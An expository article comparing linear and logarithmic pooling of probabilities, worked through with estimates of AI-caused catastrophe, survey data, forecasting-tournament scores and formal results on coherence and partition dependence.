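# Linear and logarithmic pooling of AI catastrophe probabilities

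## Two ways to average probabilities

Opinion pooling means combining several probabilities for the same event into one. Statisticians have studied it since the 1960s, usually for panels of experts. It matters in the debate about AI risk because estimates there differ so widely that the choice of method can strongly affect the result. The event is a catastrophe in which AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. Many writers call this "doom", though their definitions and time limits vary. The two common rules are linear pooling, which averages the probabilities themselves, and logarithmic pooling, which averages their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The rules give nearly the same result when all the estimates are in the middle of the range, but they can differ fivefold or more when some are very low or very high.

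Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe include many very low and very high numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the answers of 241 language models with those of 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The researchers' probabilities of extinction or a similar disempowerment ran from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. That mean is a linear pool in which every researcher counts equally, so anyone who quotes 16% as the view of AI researchers has chosen linear pooling. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and a group of concerned participants put it at 25%.

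Lohn argues from gaps like this that analysts should report more than one number. A single probability mixes the strength of the evidence with ignorance, so Lohn wants analysts to also report "Belief" (how much the evidence supports catastrophe) and "Plausibility" (what remains after subtracting the evidence against it). This is a fair complaint about what a stated 25% means, but anyone who wants to compare AI with other risks by expected losses still needs a probability, and so has to pool estimates somehow.

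One person can face the same problem. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario that the AI company considered plausible. In optimistic scenarios, existing safety techniques are largely sufficient and catastrophic safety failures are very unlikely. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, and the safety problem is essentially unsolvable. A reader who finds all three credible has a different probability of catastrophe for each and needs to combine them into one.

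### Odds and log-odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39. Raising *e* to the power of the log-odds gives back the odds, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives back the probability. For example, log-odds of 2 give odds of about 7.39 and a probability of 7.39/8.39, or about 88%.

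Log-odds are zero at 50% and approach negative infinity near 0% and positive infinity near 100%, which stretches out both ends of the probability scale. A drop from 10% to 1% is nine percentage points and a drop from 1% to 0.1% is less than one, but the two drops are about the same size in log-odds (2.4 and 2.3). This stretching causes most of the difference between the two pooling rules.

### The two formulas

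Each rule gives input number $i$, with probability $p_i$, a weight $w_i$. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Linear pooling takes the weighted mean of the probabilities:

$$P = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Logarithmic pooling takes the weighted mean of the log-odds, where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then converts the result back into a probability:

$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = \sum_i w_i \operatorname{logit}(p_i)$$

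With equal weights, the linear pool of two estimates of 10% and 0.1% is (10% + 0.1%)/2 = 5.05%. The logarithmic pool averages their log-odds, −2.20 and −6.91, to get −4.55. This corresponds to odds of about 0.0105, or 1 to 95, and a probability of about 1.04%. Replacing 0.1% with 0.001% barely changes the linear pool, from 5.05% to 5.0005%, but lowers the logarithmic pool from 1.04% to about 0.1%.

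Averaging log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds (multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root), so many writers call it geometric pooling. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling* that taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead does not always give a coherent set of probabilities. In the example, the geometric mean of 10% and 0.1% is 1%, and the geometric mean of the two probabilities of *no* catastrophe, 90% and 99.9%, is 94.8%. These add up to only 95.8%. Dividing each by that total makes them sum to 100% and gives 1.04% for catastrophe, the same answer as averaging the log-odds.

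The logarithmic rule does not work well with estimates of exactly 0% or 100%. An estimate of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so if it has any weight, it pulls the pool to 0% regardless of the other estimates. An estimate of 100% does the reverse, and a panel containing both, like the researchers in Kauk's comparison, has no logarithmic pool at all. For this reason, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) defines the rule only for people who give every possibility a probability above zero. Anyone applying it to raw survey answers has to drop the zeros or replace them with a small number, and the choice of number can greatly change the result. In the previous example, the difference between 0.1% and 0.001% changed the pooled estimate tenfold.

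The other, less well-known feature is that with more than two outcomes, the logarithmic pool depends on how finely one divides them. Suppose one forecaster gives 9% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment without extinction, while another gives 1% and 9%. Both put catastrophe at 10%, so pooling their answers to the yes-or-no question gives 10% under either rule. But pooling logarithmically over the three outcomes (extinction, disempowerment, neither) lowers the total for catastrophe to 6.25%. The linear pool stays at 10% because its probability for an event depends only on the probabilities that people gave to that event. The formula above treats catastrophe as a single yes-or-no event, as most published estimates do.

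Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to a 1961 article by Stone "or even Laplace", and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) still calls it the prevalent method. According to Wallis's *Combining Forecasts* (2011), Genest and Zidek's survey *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) found that the logarithmic pool first appeared in an unpublished 1972 manuscript by Michael Bacharach, who credited Peter Hammond. No copy of the manuscript seems to survive. Genest and Zidek favored the logarithmic pool mainly for its external Bayesianity, the property that pooling and then updating on agreed evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling. Around 2021, people on online forums about forecasting and AI risk took up the question of which pool to use, and some began to recommend averaging log-odds by default.

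### Pooling scenarios and pooling people

The formulas do not care where the probabilities come from, but there are two quite different things one might feed into them.

Scenarios are mutually exclusive accounts of how the world works. If the list is complete, exactly one is true, and each scenario's weight is the probability that it is true. Anthropic attached no numbers to its three scenarios, so suppose a reader gives the optimistic scenario a 30% chance of being true and a 1% probability of catastrophe, the intermediate one 50% and 20%, and the pessimistic one 20% and 90%. The linear pool is 0.3 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.2 × 90%, or 28.3%. The logarithmic pool of the same inputs is about 16%. The gap widens when the scenarios are more extreme, and the choice of rule strongly affects how far a benign scenario (one in which catastrophe is unlikely) can lower an estimate near 100%.

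With people, the inputs are the final estimates of several forecasters, and the weights set how much each forecaster counts. Dietrich and List suggest that a weight could reflect competence, and equal weights are the usual choice when nobody can tell who is more competent. A weight need not be the probability that a forecaster is "the correct one", since all of them may be somewhat wrong. The purpose also differs. One reason to pool, according to Pettigrew and Weisberg, is to benefit from other people's evidence when one hears only their conclusions. Bayes' rule could do this in principle, but it requires a prior view on what the other person was likely to conclude under each hypothesis, which people often lack.

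The inputs also mean different things. A 90% inside the pessimistic scenario is the probability of catastrophe *if* that scenario is true, and doubts about the scenario belong in its weight. A forecaster's 90% may be an all-things-considered estimate, which already allows for the chance that the forecaster's reasoning is wrong, or it may be the output of a single argument, with no such allowance. It is often unclear which kind a published figure is. People can easily switch from one kind of pooling to the other by treating "this forecaster is right" as a scenario, and much of the dispute over the two rules is about whether that step is legitimate.

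### Calibration and scoring

One way to choose between pooling rules is to test them on questions whose answers are now known. A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often such events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should occur. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who gives every day a 30% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

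Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling one case from another. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both scores. A forecast of 50% gets 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the log score whatever happens.

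Forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risks illustrate both methods. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). In one question, participants forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The organisers report in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%. The table shows scores for both groups and for the two equal-weight pools of their forecasts.

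| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| Linear pool | 5.45% | 0.894 | 2.91 |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.5% | 0.912 | 3.10 |

The linear pool did better here only because the unlikely event happened and AI won the gold medal. Its advantage on the log score was about 0.19. If AI had missed the gold medal, the logarithmic pool would have been ahead by about 0.01. Over many questions with forecasts like these, the linear pool would do better only if such events happened more than about one time in twenty. A single result is not enough to judge which pool is better calibrated.

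The two scores also penalize extreme misses differently. If the superforecasters had said 0.023% instead of 2.3%, their Brier score would have risen only from 0.955 to just under 1, the worst possible score. Their log score, which has no upper limit, would have more than doubled to 8.4. A pooling rule that often produces very small probabilities therefore risks a much larger penalty under the log score.

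Nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe in time for the score to be useful, and accuracy on shorter questions has so far been a poor substitute. Combining judgments helped in the tournament, where the median forecast improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. But participants' accuracy on the resolved questions did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risks, so there is little reason in that data to give one side of the AI debate more weight than the other.

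## How much a benign scenario lowers an extreme estimate

Suppose someone's main picture of AI development, the grim scenario, makes catastrophe nearly certain, but they accept that a benign scenario may be true instead. Catastrophe has probability $g$ in the grim scenario and $q$ in the benign one. They give the benign scenario weight $w$ and the grim scenario weight $1-w$. In the running example, $g$ is 99.9%, $q$ is 5% and $w$ is 10%.

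### The cap under linear pooling

The linear pool of the two scenarios is

$$P = (1-w)\,g + w\,q$$

Since $g$ cannot exceed 1, the pool cannot exceed the value it has when $g = 1$:

$$P \le (1-w) + w\,q = 1 - w(1-q)$$

The benign scenario adds $w(1-q)$ to the pooled probability of *no* catastrophe, however likely catastrophe is in the grim scenario. In the example this contribution is 10% × 95% = 9.5%, so the pooled probability of catastrophe cannot exceed 90.5%. It is 90.4% when the grim scenario's probability of catastrophe is 99.9%, and raising that to 99.9999% only brings the pooled probability to just under 90.5%.

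The cap depends mostly on the benign scenario's weight. Reducing $q$ from 5% to zero lowers the cap only from 90.5% to 90%, while doubling the weight lowers it to 81%. The effects of several benign scenarios add up, so two with 5% weight each lower the cap as much as one with 10%. The formula shows that near-certainty of catastrophe requires a very small total weight on benign scenarios. It doesn't show that nobody should be nearly certain, although some people conclude that from it.

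### The same scenarios under logarithmic pooling

Raising *e* to the power of both sides of the logarithmic formula turns its weighted sum into a product of odds:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{g}{1-g}\right)^{1-w}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{w}$$

The odds of catastrophe are 999 to 1 in the grim scenario and 1 to 19 in the benign one. Raising 999 to the power 0.9 gives about 501, and raising 1/19 to the power 0.1 gives about 0.745. Multiplying these gives pooled odds of about 373 to 1, or a probability of 99.7%. The benign scenario therefore raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.1% to about 0.27% under logarithmic pooling, compared with 9.6% under linear pooling.

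Logarithmic pooling puts no cap below 100% on the pooled probability. As $g$ approaches 1, the grim scenario's odds grow without limit, and so do the pooled odds. When $g$ is 99.9999%, the logarithmic pool is 99.9995%. Making the benign scenario more reassuring lowers the pool only a little. For a benign scenario with a 10% weight to bring the pool down from 99.7% to 90%, its probability of catastrophe would have to be about 1 in 280 quadrillion.

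The table keeps the two scenarios fixed at 99.9% and 5% and changes only the weight.

| Weight on the benign scenario | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 80.9% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 71.4% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| 70% | 33.5% | 50.3% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 12.4% |

The linear pool falls by about 0.95 percentage points for every point of weight. The logarithmic pool falls along a straight line too, but in log-odds, so the probability hardly changes at first and then drops quickly. Solving each formula for the weight that brings the pool down to some target $t$ gives

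$$w_{\text{linear}} = \frac{g-t}{g-q}, \qquad w_{\text{log}} = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(g)-\operatorname{logit}(t)}{\operatorname{logit}(g)-\operatorname{logit}(q)}$$

The linear pool stays above 99% only while the benign scenario's weight is below about 1%, whereas the logarithmic pool stays above 99% up to a weight of about 23%. The pools fall to 50% at weights of about 53% and 70%, respectively. If the grim scenario's probability is 99.9999% instead, the linear thresholds barely change, but the logarithmic ones rise to 55% and 82%. Someone using the logarithmic pool could then think the benign scenario more likely than not and still report a 99% chance of catastrophe.

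That may well be a reason to reject logarithmic pooling for scenarios, but Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right rule depends on what the numbers represent and how their sources are related, not on the arithmetic alone.

### The floor under low estimates

The linear pool has a lower bound as well as a cap. A scenario with weight $v$ and catastrophe probability $h$ adds $vh$ to the pool, and no other scenario can subtract from it, so the pool is at least $vh$.

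Suppose someone puts 90% weight on a scenario where catastrophe has a 0.1% probability and 10% on one where it has a 99.9% probability. Linear pooling gives about 10%, of which the second scenario contributes 9.99 percentage points. Logarithmic pooling gives odds of $999^{0.1} \times (1/999)^{0.9}$, or about 1 to 251, which is a probability of 0.4%, lower than the linear result by a factor of about 25.

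Linear pooling pulls estimates near 100% down and estimates near 0% up, so it does not favour optimists. Anyone who cites the cap against a forecaster at 99.9% must also accept the floor. For example, a sceptic who gives the grim scenario a 10% weight cannot then report a risk of 1%.

Supporters of logarithmic pooling consider the floor a fault. Jaime Sevilla, who favors averaging log-odds, objected in the comments under Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) that linear pooling defers too much to people with high estimates. In a panel of ten with equal weights, the linear average can't fall below a tenth of any one member's estimate, however low the other nine are.

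The opposite complaint is that logarithmic pooling gives a single source too much influence. Changing one input moves a linear pool by at most that input's weight, even if the input goes from 0% to 100%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that because log-odds are unbounded, one unreliable source can have an arbitrarily large effect on a logarithmic pool. With equal weights, two estimates from the essay, 10% and 0.0000000001%, give a linear pool of about 5% but a logarithmic pool of about 1 in 3 million.

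Whether that sensitivity is good or bad depends on where the tiny probability came from. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats it as an advantage, because a pool should take experts seriously when they assign low probabilities, which a careful person would not do without strong evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a counterexample in which one expert assigns the same probability, about one in a million, to every possible sequence of the next 20 coin flips, while another assigns 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert makes the remarkable claim, although the first has the more extreme probability. A very low probability can be the starting estimate before anyone has seen evidence.

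This matters for AI risk because people disagree about the prior probability of catastrophe. A forecaster who says 0.01% may have found a strong argument against catastrophe, or may just think that events like human extinction almost never happen, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

### Inputs of exactly 0% or 100%

A single input of exactly 0% or 100% forces the logarithmic pool to the same value, because the input's log-odds are infinite. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, call this the "0/1 forcing property". It works as a veto, which a linear pool lacks unless one input has all the weight.

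The running example shows how abrupt this is. If the probability of catastrophe in the benign scenario is 0.1% instead of 5%, the logarithmic pool is 99.6%. If someone rounds that 0.1% down to zero, the logarithmic pool drops to 0%, even though they consider the benign scenario only 10% likely. The linear pool is about 90% in both cases.

A veto makes sense when a zero means the event is known to be impossible. Allard and colleagues find it convenient in geology for reproducing sequences of sediment layers. But a survey answer of 0% to a question about AI catastrophe is usually a small probability rounded down, or a sign that the respondent didn't think the question worth much effort.

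Ted Sanders, another contest entrant, objected in the comments under Schukraft's post that a single 0% would reduce a logarithmic pool of survey answers to zero, which Sanders called "wrong on its face". Sevilla replied that one can safely ignore anyone who answers zero, since they are not taking the situation seriously. Sevilla also suggested clipping the answers at the 5th and 95th percentiles, which replaces anything more extreme with the value at the cutoff. This would not work for the 2023 survey of AI researchers, because the 5th percentile of their answers was 0%, so the zeros would remain. Allard and colleagues instead suggest clipping to a fixed range, such as 0.1% to 99.9%. That always gives an answer, but it treats a considered estimate of one in a million as one in a thousand.

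The formula becomes 0/0 when the pool contains both a 0% and a 100%, and Tammet and colleagues note that software returning 50% in this case is following a convention, not the rule. Replacing the two inputs with numbers very close to them shows why 50% is arbitrary. If the inputs are $\varepsilon$ and $1-\delta$, with equal weights and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ tiny, the pooled odds are about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. The pool is 50% when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are equal, but about 9% when the inputs are 0.01% and 99%. The result depends on *how* close each input is to certainty, and writing the inputs as 0% and 100% loses that information.

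In a logarithmic pool, a very small probability can act almost as a veto. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), which compares ways of combining experts' probability distributions, uses linear pooling and lists the veto as one of two problems with logarithmic pooling. The other is that when experts' distributions barely overlap, the pool can put most of its probability in the gap between them. For example, suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of happening in the 2030s, 9.99% in the 2040s and 0.01% in the 2050s, and another gives the same numbers in reverse order. Each nearly rules out the decade the other thinks most likely. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives the 2040s an 84% chance, although both forecasters put it at about 10%.

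### Which pool is more extreme

In most of these examples the logarithmic pool is further from 50% than the linear one. When all the inputs lie on the same side of 50%, this always holds, and the reason is the curvature of the log-odds function. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026), a paper on health economics that runs into the same problem when averaging patients' risks, gives the second derivative:

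$$\frac{d^2}{dp^2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{2p-1}{p^2(1-p)^2}$$

This is negative below 50% and positive above it, so the curve bends downward in the lower half and upward in the upper half. By Jensen's inequality, where a curve bends downward, the average of its values is no higher than its value at the average. If all the inputs are below 50%, the mean of their log-odds is no higher than the log-odds of their mean, so the logarithmic pool is no higher than the linear pool. If all the inputs are above 50%, the inequality reverses. In both cases, the pools are equal only if all the inputs with nonzero weight are equal.

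For inputs that are close together, the paper's second-order approximation gives the size of the gap. If $m$ is the mean of the probabilities and $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ their weighted variance, then

$$\operatorname{logit}(P_{\text{log}}) - \operatorname{logit}(P_{\text{linear}}) \approx \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2m-1}{m^2(1-m)^2}\cdot\operatorname{Var}(p)$$

With inputs of 80% and 90%, the linear pool is 85%, and both the approximation and the exact formula give a logarithmic pool of 85.7%. The approximation's denominator shrinks quickly near 0% and 100%, so the same spread between inputs makes the two pools differ by much more there.

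People often claim that logarithmic pools are *always* more extreme. This is true for two inputs with equal weights, even when they lie on opposite sides of 50%. Write the inputs as $m+d$ and $m-d$. The square of the logarithmic pool's odds is then

$$\frac{m^2-d^2}{(1-m)^2-d^2}$$

and the square of the linear pool's odds is $m^2/(1-m)^2$. Subtracting the same $d^2$ from the top and the bottom takes a larger share of whichever is smaller. If $m$ is above 50%, the bottom is smaller and the odds go up. If $m$ is below 50%, they go down. Tammet and colleagues prove the related result that, for two equally weighted inputs strictly between 0% and 100%, both pools always fall on the same side of 50%. Anyone who tests the claim on pairs of numbers will therefore never find an exception.

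With more than two equally weighted forecasts, the logarithmic pool can be closer to 50% than the linear pool and on the other side of it. For example, forecasts of 90%, 90%, 90% and 0.01% have a linear pool of 67.5%. The three high forecasts have log-odds of about 2.2 each, or 6.6 in total, but the one very confident sceptic outweighs them with log-odds of −9.2. The average is about −0.65, which gives a logarithmic pool of about 34%, slightly closer to 50% than the linear pool.

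With unequal weights, the claim can fail even for two inputs. In the running example, the linear pool is below 50% and the logarithmic pool is above it when the benign scenario has a weight between about 53% and 70%. The logarithmic pool is closer to 50% than the linear pool when that weight is between about 65% and 84%.

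## Averaging across scenarios when only one can be true

When the inputs are scenarios and three conditions hold, the linear pool follows from the rules of probability, and anyone who reports a different number contradicts their own inputs. The choice between the two pools therefore doesn't depend on which result looks more sensible.

### The argument from total probability

The conditions are:

1. The scenarios are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so exactly one of them is true.
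2. Each input is the probability of catastrophe given that its scenario is true.
3. Each weight is the probability that its scenario is true.

Write $C$ for catastrophe and $S_1, \dots, S_n$ for the scenarios. Since exactly one scenario is true, any catastrophe happens in exactly one of them. The probability of catastrophe is therefore the sum of the probabilities of "$C$ and $S_1$", "$C$ and $S_2$" and so on. By the definition of conditional probability, each of these equals $P(S_i)\,P(C \mid S_i)$, which gives

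$$P(C) = \sum_i P(S_i)\,P(C \mid S_i)$$

This is the law of total probability. Under the second and third conditions, $P(C \mid S_i)$ is the input $p_i$ and $P(S_i)$ is the weight $w_i$, so the formula is the linear pool. The derivation holds however extreme the inputs are.

The running example shows what goes wrong with any other answer. There is a 9.5% chance that the benign scenario is true and no catastrophe happens, but the logarithmic pool gives only a 0.27% chance of no catastrophe overall. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe can't be smaller than the chance that the benign scenario is true and catastrophe is avoided.

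The same law applies when someone changes their mind about which scenario is true. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, imagine a reader who is 40% confident that a candidate will win an election and then sees a columnist's estimate of 80%. The reader first combines the two opinions into a new probability $x$ that the candidate wins. Then they use the law of total probability to update everything that depends on it, such as whether the candidate's party wins a majority:

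$$P'(\text{majority}) = x\,P(\text{majority} \mid \text{win}) + (1-x)\,P(\text{majority} \mid \text{loss})$$

Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that, under certain assumptions, the reader should get $x$ by multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them, which gives about 73% rather than 60%. The second step is the same for any $x$. A panel on AI risk could use any rule to agree on a probability for the grim scenario, but it would still have to average linearly across the scenarios. This two-step method assumes that the new opinion affects only the weights. If a columnist also gives the reader a reason to think the grim scenario is less deadly than they had assumed, the reader also has to lower the probability of catastrophe in that scenario.

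### When the conditions fail

Averaging across overlapping scenarios can give a badly wrong answer even if their weights add up to 100%. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI progress will be slow and a 50% chance that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) will be easy. The table gives the reader's probability for each combination, followed by the probability of catastrophe if that combination occurs.

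| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is slow | 30% likely, 1% risk | 20% likely, 20% risk |
| Progress is fast | 20% likely, 10% risk | 30% likely, 90% risk |

The probability of catastrophe is 8.6% if progress is slow and 4.6% if alignment is easy. The equal-weight average of these two is 6.6%, but it counts the top-left cell, where both conditions hold, twice and omits the bottom-right cell, where neither holds and most of the risk lies. The linear pool over all four cells is 33.3%.

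An incomplete list of scenarios is a less serious problem, because one can bound the error. If the grim scenario has a probability of 80%, the benign one 10%, and undescribed possibilities the remaining 10%, the total risk is between 80.4% and 90.4%. Rescaling the two known weights to sum to 100% gives 89.4%, but this assumes that the undescribed possibilities are as dangerous on average as the described ones.

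The second condition fails when an input already allows for the other scenarios. Suppose a forecaster reports 90.4% as their overall estimate, which already gives the benign scenario its 10% weight. A reader who mistakes this for the risk in the grim scenario and pools it with 5% again gets 81.9%, so the benign scenario has lowered the estimate twice. Repeating this step indefinitely would bring the estimate down to almost 5% without any new information.

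The probabilities being averaged also have to cover the whole period of interest. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% a year in one scenario and 0.1% a year in another, and both scenarios are equally likely. Over ten years, the risks are 65.1% and 1.0%, so the pooled risk is 33.1%. Averaging the annual risks instead gives 5.05% for the first year, and treating that as constant gives 40.4% over ten years. This is too high because each year without a catastrophe makes the safer scenario more likely, which lowers the pooled risk for the following year.

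The most common mistake is treating weights that express trust in forecasters as the probabilities of scenarios, because an equally weighted panel looks just like a list of equally likely scenarios. Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case where treating forecasters as scenarios is legitimate. In that case, one expert gives well-calibrated probabilities that use all the available information, the others have nothing useful to add, and the reader can't tell which expert is which even after seeing their answers.

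A commenter on the essay imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The linear average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. But this average treats each person as having a 10% chance of being right, and nobody who knows how lotteries work thinks the tenth person's chance is that high.

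Another commenter replied with a case where the odd one out is right. The question is whether someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence and say about 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so nobody can choose the right weights from the numbers alone.

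The linear pool therefore needs some other defence when it combines different people's probabilities. Dietrich and List argue that it has a "procedural" justification, as a way of representing a group's opinions, but not an "epistemic" one, as a way of making the best use of what the members know.

### A two-stage coin flip

A commenter on an essay about AI risk tested the rules with an example. Someone flips a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one with a 99% chance of heads and the other with a 1% chance, and then flips the chosen coin. The overall chance of heads is 50%, but the commenter objected that the geometric mean of the two probabilities is only 9.9%. The essay had averaged log-odds, however, and the log-odds of 99% and 1% cancel out, so linear and logarithmic pooling both give the correct 50% in this example.

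The linear and logarithmic pools differ if the first flip is not fair. Suppose it picks the 99% coin nine times out of ten. In 1,000 rounds, it picks that coin about 900 times, producing about 891 heads, and the other coin about 100 times, producing about one. The chance of heads is therefore 89.2%, which is the linear pool, while the logarithmic pool is 97.5%.

The logarithmic pool can also be too low. In a later example from the same commenter, a player wins only if two coins both land heads. The first is fair, and the second has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. If those two chances are equally likely, the player wins 25% of the time, which matches the linear pool. The logarithmic pool is about 9%.

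The running example works like the biased version of the game. Over a long series of draws, the grim scenario would come up 90% of the time and the benign one 10%, each with its own chance of catastrophe, so catastrophe would happen in 90.4% of draws. The table shows the average scores of someone who reports the same pool every time.

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 90.4% | 99.7% |
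| Average Brier score | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| Average log score | 0.32 | 0.57 |

When catastrophe happens, the logarithmic pool does slightly better than the linear pool, with a log score of 0.003 against 0.10 (lower is better). In the 9.6% of draws without a catastrophe, it scores 5.92 against the linear pool's 2.34, so it does worse on average.

No other fixed forecast could beat the linear pool here. If an event happens with frequency $f$ and a forecaster always reports $r$, the average log score is

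$$-f \ln r - (1-f)\ln(1-r)$$

Its derivative with respect to $r$ is $-f/r + (1-f)/(1-r)$, which is zero only when $r = f$. This is the minimum, so the best forecast is the true frequency. The true frequency also minimizes the average Brier score.

This test assumes the inputs and weights are correct. If the benign scenario came up in fewer than about 2.7% of draws instead of 10%, the logarithmic pool would have the better log score. But that would be a reason to lower the scenario's weight, and the linear pool with the corrected weight would again do best.

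### Three outcomes that don't add up

Mennen also objects that averaging log-odds can give inconsistent probabilities, whether the averaging is across people or scenarios. For example, three experts are forecasting which one of outcomes A, B and C will happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The odds for A are 1, 1/3 and 1/3, and their geometric mean is about 0.48, or a probability of 32.5%. By symmetry B and C also get 32.5%, so the total is only 97.4%. Pooling the experts' probabilities for "A or B" directly gives 67.5%, but adding the pooled probabilities for A and B gives 65%. Linear pooling gives each outcome exactly one third.

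Some commenters replied that the fix is easy. If we know that exactly one of the outcomes will happen, we can rescale the three results to add up to 100%. Pooling the experts' whole distributions (taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and then rescaling) also gives one third each.

Mennen replied that the answer then depends on which questions people ask. A has a probability of 32.5% if the experts give only their probabilities for A, and 33.3% if they also give them for B and C. Under this method, asking about B and C separately can never lower A's probability. If people know beforehand that learning something can only raise their estimate, they should have raised it already, so the increase can't be justified by treating the experts' disagreement about B and C as evidence for A.

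The one-way shift comes from a property of geometric means. Suppose expert $i$ gives B and C probabilities $b_i$ and $c_i$. With $n$ equally weighted experts,

$$\prod_i (b_i + c_i)^{1/n} \;\ge\; \prod_i b_i^{1/n} + \prod_i c_i^{1/n}$$

The left side is the share of "not A" before rescaling when it is treated as one outcome, and the right side is its share when it is split into B and C. Splitting can't increase this share, and any decrease raises A's probability after rescaling. The two sides are equal when the experts agree on how to divide "not A" between B and C.

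Anyone who pools AI forecasts logarithmically can therefore move the answer in either direction by choosing which outcomes to split. Splitting catastrophe into extinction and disempowerment lowered a unanimous 10% to 6.25% in the earlier example, but splitting the good outcomes can raise it. Suppose two forecasters both put catastrophe at 10%. One gives 80% to powerful AI turning out safe and 10% to nobody building it, and the other gives 10% and 80%. Pooling over these three outcomes raises the probability of catastrophe to 15%.

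The property that rules this out is eventwise independence. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, define it as the requirement that a group's probability for a proposition depend only on the members' probabilities for that proposition. As Pettigrew and Weisberg note, Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) showed that only linear pooling both meets this requirement and preserves unanimous probabilities. (With just two outcomes there is nothing to split, so the result needs at least three.)

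The reason is roughly as follows. Suppose a single function $f$ turns the members' probabilities for any event into the group's. If A and B exclude each other, the group's probability for "A or B" must be the sum of its probabilities for each. This means that

$$f(a_1 + b_1, \dots, a_n + b_n) = f(a_1, \dots, a_n) + f(b_1, \dots, b_n)$$

If $f$ stays between 0 and 1, this means it must be a weighted sum. The weights must then add up to 1 to preserve unanimity.

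The trade-off is that linear pooling does not preserve independence. Even if every group member considers two events independent, the events may be dependent under the pooled probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew count this against linear pooling as a rule for groups, but it is the right behaviour when averaging across scenarios. Suppose two safeguards fail independently within each of two equally likely scenarios, with a 90% chance each in a grim scenario and 10% in a benign one. Each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that both fail is 41%, not 25%, because one failure makes the grim scenario more likely, and therefore the other failure too.

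### Which outcomes to pool over

When pooling people's opinions, dependence on how the outcomes are divided doesn't necessarily rule out logarithmic pooling. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg define the pool only relative to a chosen partition, meaning a list of mutually exclusive and exhaustive possibilities.

Their results imply that the choice of partition can matter even for a coin. Suppose two people start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. One then sees ten heads in ten tosses, and the other sees five heads in ten different tosses. Their probabilities that the next toss lands heads are 91.7% and 50%. Pooling those two numbers logarithmically gives 76.8%. If they instead pool their probabilities for each possible bias, the probability of heads is 70.8%, the same as the linear average of their two predictions. If they pool their probabilities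 for every possible sequence of tosses, it is 72.7%, the same as if they had shared all their evidence. The partition into sequences is therefore the best one here, but using it requires far more information than a single forecast contains.

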